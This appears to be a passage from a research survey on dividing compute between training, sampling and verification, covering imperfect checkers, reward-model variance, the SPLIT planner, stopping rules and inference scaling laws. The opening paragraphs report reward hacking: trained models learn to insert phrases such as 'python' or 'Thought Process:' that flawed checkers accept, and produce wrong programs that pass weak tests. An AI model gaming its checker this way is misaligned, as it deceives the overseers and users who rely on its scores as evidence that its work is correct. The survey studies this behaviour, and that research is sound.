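Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn to trigger them. In controlled arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A checker that also accepted any answer opening with "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. When the faulty rule applied only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the untrained model produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

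Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. In one run in the survey, training on the judge's verdicts turned 94% of the model's outputs into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. This would be a minor problem for best-of-k with a model that hadn't been trained on those verdicts, because it would rarely write the phrase.

Zhang tested the milder flaws of a real test suite by training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, with either the original tests (about three per task) or the extended ones (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The wrong programs that earned a reward were mostly of types the model already wrote before training, and they didn't become more common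 over the 400 training steps.

Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to plan ahead. The result held in two other model families, but all the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained only briefly. It also applies only to a short final stage of training, after the developer has paid for most of the model.

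If a model does learn to exploit its checker, selecting with the same checker helps little. Suppose 60% of a model's programs after training are correct, 35% are wrong but pass the tests, and 5% fail. The precision ceiling, which is the share of passing programs that are correct, is then 60/95, or 63%, so unlimited sampling adds only three points. A separate checker that accepted all the correct programs and a tenth of the wrong ones would raise the ceiling to 94%.

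### Why a good reward for selection can be poor for training

Best-of-k needs only the right ranking, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the model being trained usually writes. As the variance of these scores shrinks, the time needed to improve the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3.

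In the earlier example of 17 × 24, best-of-3 works equally well with the accurate judge (scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1) and the harsh one (0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). If the model writes the three answers equally often, the accurate judge's scores have 13 times the variance, so the lower bound on training time is about 2.4 times as high with the harsh judge. Scaling up the harsh judge's scores would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with a reward model that gives rare answers widely different scores and all the common ones almost the same score.

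The paper's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, show the same effect. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward. One training reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. Five others ranked only 59–66% of pairs correctly but had about three to six times the variance. Training on the perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect reward even worked better than training on the true reward. With long enough training, though, the imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner and could start to do harm.

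The best reward model for training also depended on the starting model. In tests of four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, none gave the largest improvement every time. A developer may therefore need one reward model for training and another for selection.

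## Tests of allocation rules on unseen tasks

The most direct tests of rules set in advance cover only inference compute. Iyengar fixed several simple rules for allocating an inference budget, ran them on tasks not used to set them, and compared the results with those of a planner that starts from a pilot. All the answers and verdicts came from data that other researchers had published.

### How the planner works

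The planner, called SPLIT, divides an inference budget between models, samples and checks.

1. On half of the tasks, run a labelled pilot, usually with 32 samples per task from each model.
2. Estimate how much solve rates differ between tasks, how often the checker accepts correct and wrong answers, and how strongly errors go together.
3. For every configuration on a list, work out how many samples the budget allows and predict the success rate.
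4. Use the configuration with the highest prediction on the other half of the tasks.

In step 2, SPLIT fits a distribution of solve rates to the pilot counts from all tasks, because a model may still be able to solve a task that it failed 32 times. For example, if the fitted distribution were a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5, which has an average of 25%, a task with 32 failures and no successes would still have about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 100 samples.

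SPLIT also estimates whether two models fail on the same tasks. On MATH, Iyengar reports a gain of 1.6 percentage points from mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. SPLIT predicted 2.4 points, and a version that treated the models' failures as independent predicted 5 points. Some versions of SPLIT also let the checker's error rates vary between tasks, since a judge may be more lenient on easy tasks.

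In step 3, SPLIT applies the success formula from the previous section to each option that fits the compute budget, then averages the results over the estimated range of tasks. One sample from the 8-billion-parameter Llama uses one unit of compute, and one from the 70-billion-parameter Llama uses 8.75, in proportion to its size. In the tests with a simulated checker, each verdict uses 0.25 units. A budget of 16 units per task therefore allows 12 samples from the small model with one verdict each, nine with three verdicts each, or one sample from the large model.

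The score is regret, which in this section means how far the chosen configuration's success rate on the held-out tasks falls below that of the listed configuration that did best on them. Iyengar averaged it over a range of budgets and over five or ten random divisions of the tasks.

### Regret on held-out tasks

The fixed rules included always using the strongest model, using the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost, asking for nine verdicts on every answer, and accepting any answer that a judge scores above 0.5. Another fixed rule, a power law adapted from *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), raises the number of samples faster than the number of verdicts as the budget grows. The table shows regret in percentage points.

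| Setting | SPLIT | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated checker | 0.54 | 11.95 (power-law rule) | 19.81 (most accurate per cost) |
| CodeContests, simulated checker | 0.82 | 0.78 (power-law rule) | 5.31 (most accurate per cost) |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (strongest model) | 3.74 (most accurate per cost) |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 (power-law rule) | 1.69 (nine verdicts) |
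| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 (power-law rule) | 3.84 (nine verdicts) |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge with a threshold | 0.33 | 2.62 (threshold of 0.5) | 3.58 (no checker) |

With the version suited to each setting, SPLIT's regret was between 0.02 and about 0.8 points, while every fixed rule had a regret of at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On SWE-bench, the version that uses the same checker error rates for every task had a regret of 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold. When SPLIT used the pilot to choose between the two versions, its regret was 0.56 points.

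Always using the strongest model loses about 12 points on MATH because the rule returns nothing when the budget is too small for one sample from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With a budget of 4, SPLIT draws three samples from the small model and succeeds 36% of the time. The loss is weak evidence against a sensible version of the rule, since any developer would fall back on the strongest model that fit the budget. The power-law rule loses nearly as much on MATH for the same reason. Iyengar paired it with the most accurate model in the pilot, which Singhi and colleagues did not propose.

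The results for judges are better evidence that a fixed rule can fail. One verdict per answer is nearly optimal on MATH-500 but loses 2.6 points on GPQA, where more verdicts help. Always asking for nine verdicts is even worse, partly because a budget of 16 then allows only one answer.

With a single attempt on SWE-bench, a checker threshold of 0.5 lowers the score from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT avoids this drop by using no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

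Regret measures the loss only against the options on the planner's list. The SWE-bench list included thresholds but not plain best-of-k, which returns the patch with the highest judge score. With two or more attempts, best-of-k beat every threshold, and at k = 16 its success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than that of the best of the three fixed thresholds. So best-of-k, which needs no pilot, would have done better here than the planner did.

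Fixed rules also tied or won in other cases. The power-law rule scored slightly higher than SPLIT on MATH-500. It was also slightly ahead on CodeContests with the simulated checker, but fell slightly behind there once costs included the measured length of the answers. With real tests on CodeContests, always using the strongest model scored 0.32 points lower than SPLIT, which chance could easily explain. If every model had the same price per token, always using the strongest model would be optimal, and SPLIT would score half a point lower.

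### Why a correct ranking is enough

SPLIT can choose well even when its predictions are poor. Let S(c) be the true success rate of configuration c and e(c) the prediction minus the truth. The planner picks ĉ because its predicted success is at least as high as that of the best configuration, c*. It follows that

$$S(c^*) - S(\hat c) \le e(\hat c) - e(c^*).$$

An error that is the same for both configurations doesn't change which one is predicted to do better. Suppose two configurations succeed 40% and 45% of the time. A developer who relies on predictions of 52% and 56% still chooses the better one, even though both predictions are more than ten points too high. With predictions of 43% and 42%, which are each off by only three points, the developer chooses the worse one and gets a success rate five points lower.

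In the MATH tests with a simulated checker, the largest prediction error among the configurations averaged 11.1 points, while the regret was 0.54. Most of the error arose because one half of the tasks happened to be harder than the other, which affected every configuration. Iyengar also proves a bound on regret for a given number of tasks, but for CodeContests the bound is about 60 points, which is too loose to guarantee the small regret observed.

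This helps less when a developer has to choose the length of a training run. If they underestimate how often the checker will accept a longer-trained model's wrong answers, their forecasts will be too high only for the longer runs. The error then doesn't cancel when the runs are compared, and it can reverse their ranking.

### Forecasts far beyond the pilot

Iyengar also used SPLIT to forecast success rates at much larger k than in the pilot, and compared its forecasts with those of a power law fitted to the same data. The table gives the average error in percentage points over all values of k from the pilot's size up to the largest tested.

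| Forecast | Largest k | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated checker | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, real tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| MATH and CodeContests, pass@k | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest judge score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

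The power law does badly with the simulated checker because it predicts that success will keep growing after it has reached the precision ceiling. With real tests, its disadvantage is much smaller. For pass@k, which has no such ceiling, it does slightly better than SPLIT.

It is also better when the system returns the highest-scoring answer. That forecast depends on how the highest scores divide between right and wrong answers, and a pilot contains few such scores. When Iyengar replaced the observed spread of extreme scores with a bell curve, the forecast at k = 16 went from about five points too high to about seven points too low. Dorner and colleagues' theorem on low and high k also concerns the highest scores.

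Iyengar also treated 175 coding systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as 175 attempts at each issue, and forecast the share of issues that at least one of them would solve. When the pilot was 4 to 32 randomly chosen systems, SPLIT's average error was 2.2 percentage points. When the pilot was a small set of the oldest systems, every method badly underestimated the share, because later systems were much stronger. A developer therefore can't simply run a pilot on last year's model and apply the results to the next one. None of the methods tried to model progress over time, though, and one that did might do better.

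### Dividing compute between solving and checking

The power-law rule comes from an attempt to find a general formula for one part of the inference budget. Singhi and colleagues had a language model write k solutions and then check each one v times by reasoning through it and giving a verdict. The system returned the solution with the highest average score. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the compute per question is proportional to

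$$k(1 + \lambda v).$$

The baseline was a majority vote over solutions, which needs no checks. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. When the compute for checking was included, however, it needed eight times as much compute as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Other models needed between 4 and 64 times as much compute to match the vote, so the budget at which checking becomes worthwhile depends on the model.

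For larger budgets, they found the best k and v at each level of compute and fitted separate power laws to k and v. The last two columns show what the exponents imply if the budget grows a hundredfold.

| Model on MATH | Exponent for k | Exponent for v | Growth in k | Growth in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 14 times | 6 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 32 times | 4 times |
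| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 24 times | 7 times |

In all three cases k should grow faster than v, so the direction of the rule seems to carry over between models, though the amounts carry over less well. A developer who applied the first row to Qwen would draw fewer than half as many samples as Qwen's own exponents imply. Part of the variation may come from the checker, because the first two models were trained as checkers and the third was not. A trained checker reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute.

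A system can also check unfinished solutions and drop the weak ones. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied how many reasoning steps the model writes between checks. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when checked every three steps, which raised its peak accuracy by about 4% compared with checking every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model, did best when checked at every step. At low budgets, frequent checks were often the safer choice for strong models too.

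If these differences are due to the models' strength, further training should also change how often a system ought to check. But Chen and colleagues compared models from different families, not one model at several stages of training.

### Deciding when to stop

Instead of fixing k, a system can look at each score as it arrives and decide whether to draw another sample. *Optimal stopping* is the mathematical theory of such decisions, and one of its classic problems, Pandora's box, closely resembles repeated sampling. Each draw uses compute and returns a random reward, and the system keeps drawing as long as the expected improvement from one more sample outweighs the compute it uses.

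Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best score so far is u, one more draw improves it by (1−u)²/2 on average. With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the system should stop once it has a score of at least 0.9. This rule takes ten draws on average and returns an average score of 0.95. Best-of-k needs 19 draws on every query to reach the same average.

This calculation assumes a known distribution of scores, but the distribution varies between prompts. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) proposes a method that learns the distribution while sampling. The method reached the same reward as best-of-k with 15–35% fewer samples on two sets of conversational prompts.

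Generating answers one at a time makes users wait, but a server can often generate 20 at once. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) therefore allows at most two batches. After the first, the system compares the expected improvement from a second batch with the compute and waiting time it predicts the batch would take. To measure improvement, it converts each score to a percentile among the model's answers to that prompt. If the best answer so far is at the 90th percentile, 20 more answers would raise the best percentile by about 5.8 points on average. At the 99th percentile, the gain would be less than 0.1 points. The system predicts the second wait from the first, so it is less likely to continue when the server is slow.

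In simulations across 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, this method matched best-of-40 with 10% fewer samples when waiting carried no penalty. It would have needed 25% fewer samples if it had known each prompt's score distribution. When waiting did carry a penalty, the combined saving in compute and time ranged from zero to 28%, depending on the size of the penalty and how much longer larger batches took. Jacobson and colleagues have not tried the method on a live server.

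Both papers measure success by the reward model's scores, not by true quality. If the reward model badly overrates an answer, the system may stop because of that score. These methods can reach a given score with less compute, but the results don't show whether the score reflects true quality.

Iyengar used correctness labels to evaluate a simpler stopping rule. If a system returns a random accepted answer, drawing more samples after the checker accepts one can't improve the chance that the returned answer is right. Stopping at the first accepted answer saved 5–25% of the compute on CodeContests at about the same success rate. Re-planning after each rejection and moving the saved compute to unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points on average. This did as well as the best fixed configuration chosen in hindsight.

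Stopping rules make it less important to know the best k for each query, but a developer still has to estimate how much compute to reserve for all queries together. That amount depends on how often the checker accepts the finished model's answers.

### Model size as a substitute for training compute

SPLIT and the stopping rules divide inference compute among existing models. Their choice between a small and a large model resembles a choice about training, because larger models usually take more compute to train. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the closest experiment to a full test of the split, also uses model size as a substitute for training compute. It compared language models of different sizes, using the same learned reward model for all of them.

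On GSM8K, they used models from the Pythia family and a majority vote that weighted each answer by its reward. Many samples from a small model worked best at low inference budgets, but the small models' accuracy leveled off and larger ones then overtook them. Their fitted equation for the best size, with N for the number of parameters and C for inference operations per question, is

$$\log_{10} C = 1.19\,\log_{10} N + 2.03.$$

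When the reward is imperfect, most of an increase in the inference budget should go to a better model and little to more samples. If the budget grows tenfold, the model should be about seven times as large, which leaves enough compute to generate only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

However, the equation can't set the split between training and inference, because Wu and colleagues don't count training compute. Comparing model sizes is also little help in deciding whether to train a model of a given size for longer. By the usual approximation of 6ND, doubling either the parameters or the training tokens doubles the training compute. But doubling the parameters also halves the number of samples that fit in a fixed inference budget, while doubling the tokens leaves that number unchanged.

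A short literature search found no experiment that varies both training compute and k while selecting with an imperfect reward, though it could have missed one. Roberts and colleagues vary both but measure pass@k, and Levi uses an exact checker. Halder and Pehlevan combine all three, but only in their regression problem. In robotics, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) reports that a learned verifier identifies the right action more reliably with more training compute and when several verifiers are used together. Those experiments vary the training of the verifier, not of the model that proposes the actions.

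The missing experiment wouldn't have to be large. A researcher could take saved models of several sizes and training lengths, like the 106 checkpoints that Roberts and colleagues used, and have one fixed judge select among k answers from each. Tasks with known answers would supply the true reward. The researcher could then fit a formula to the models with the least training compute and test whether it gives a near-optimal combination of training length and k for the models with more.
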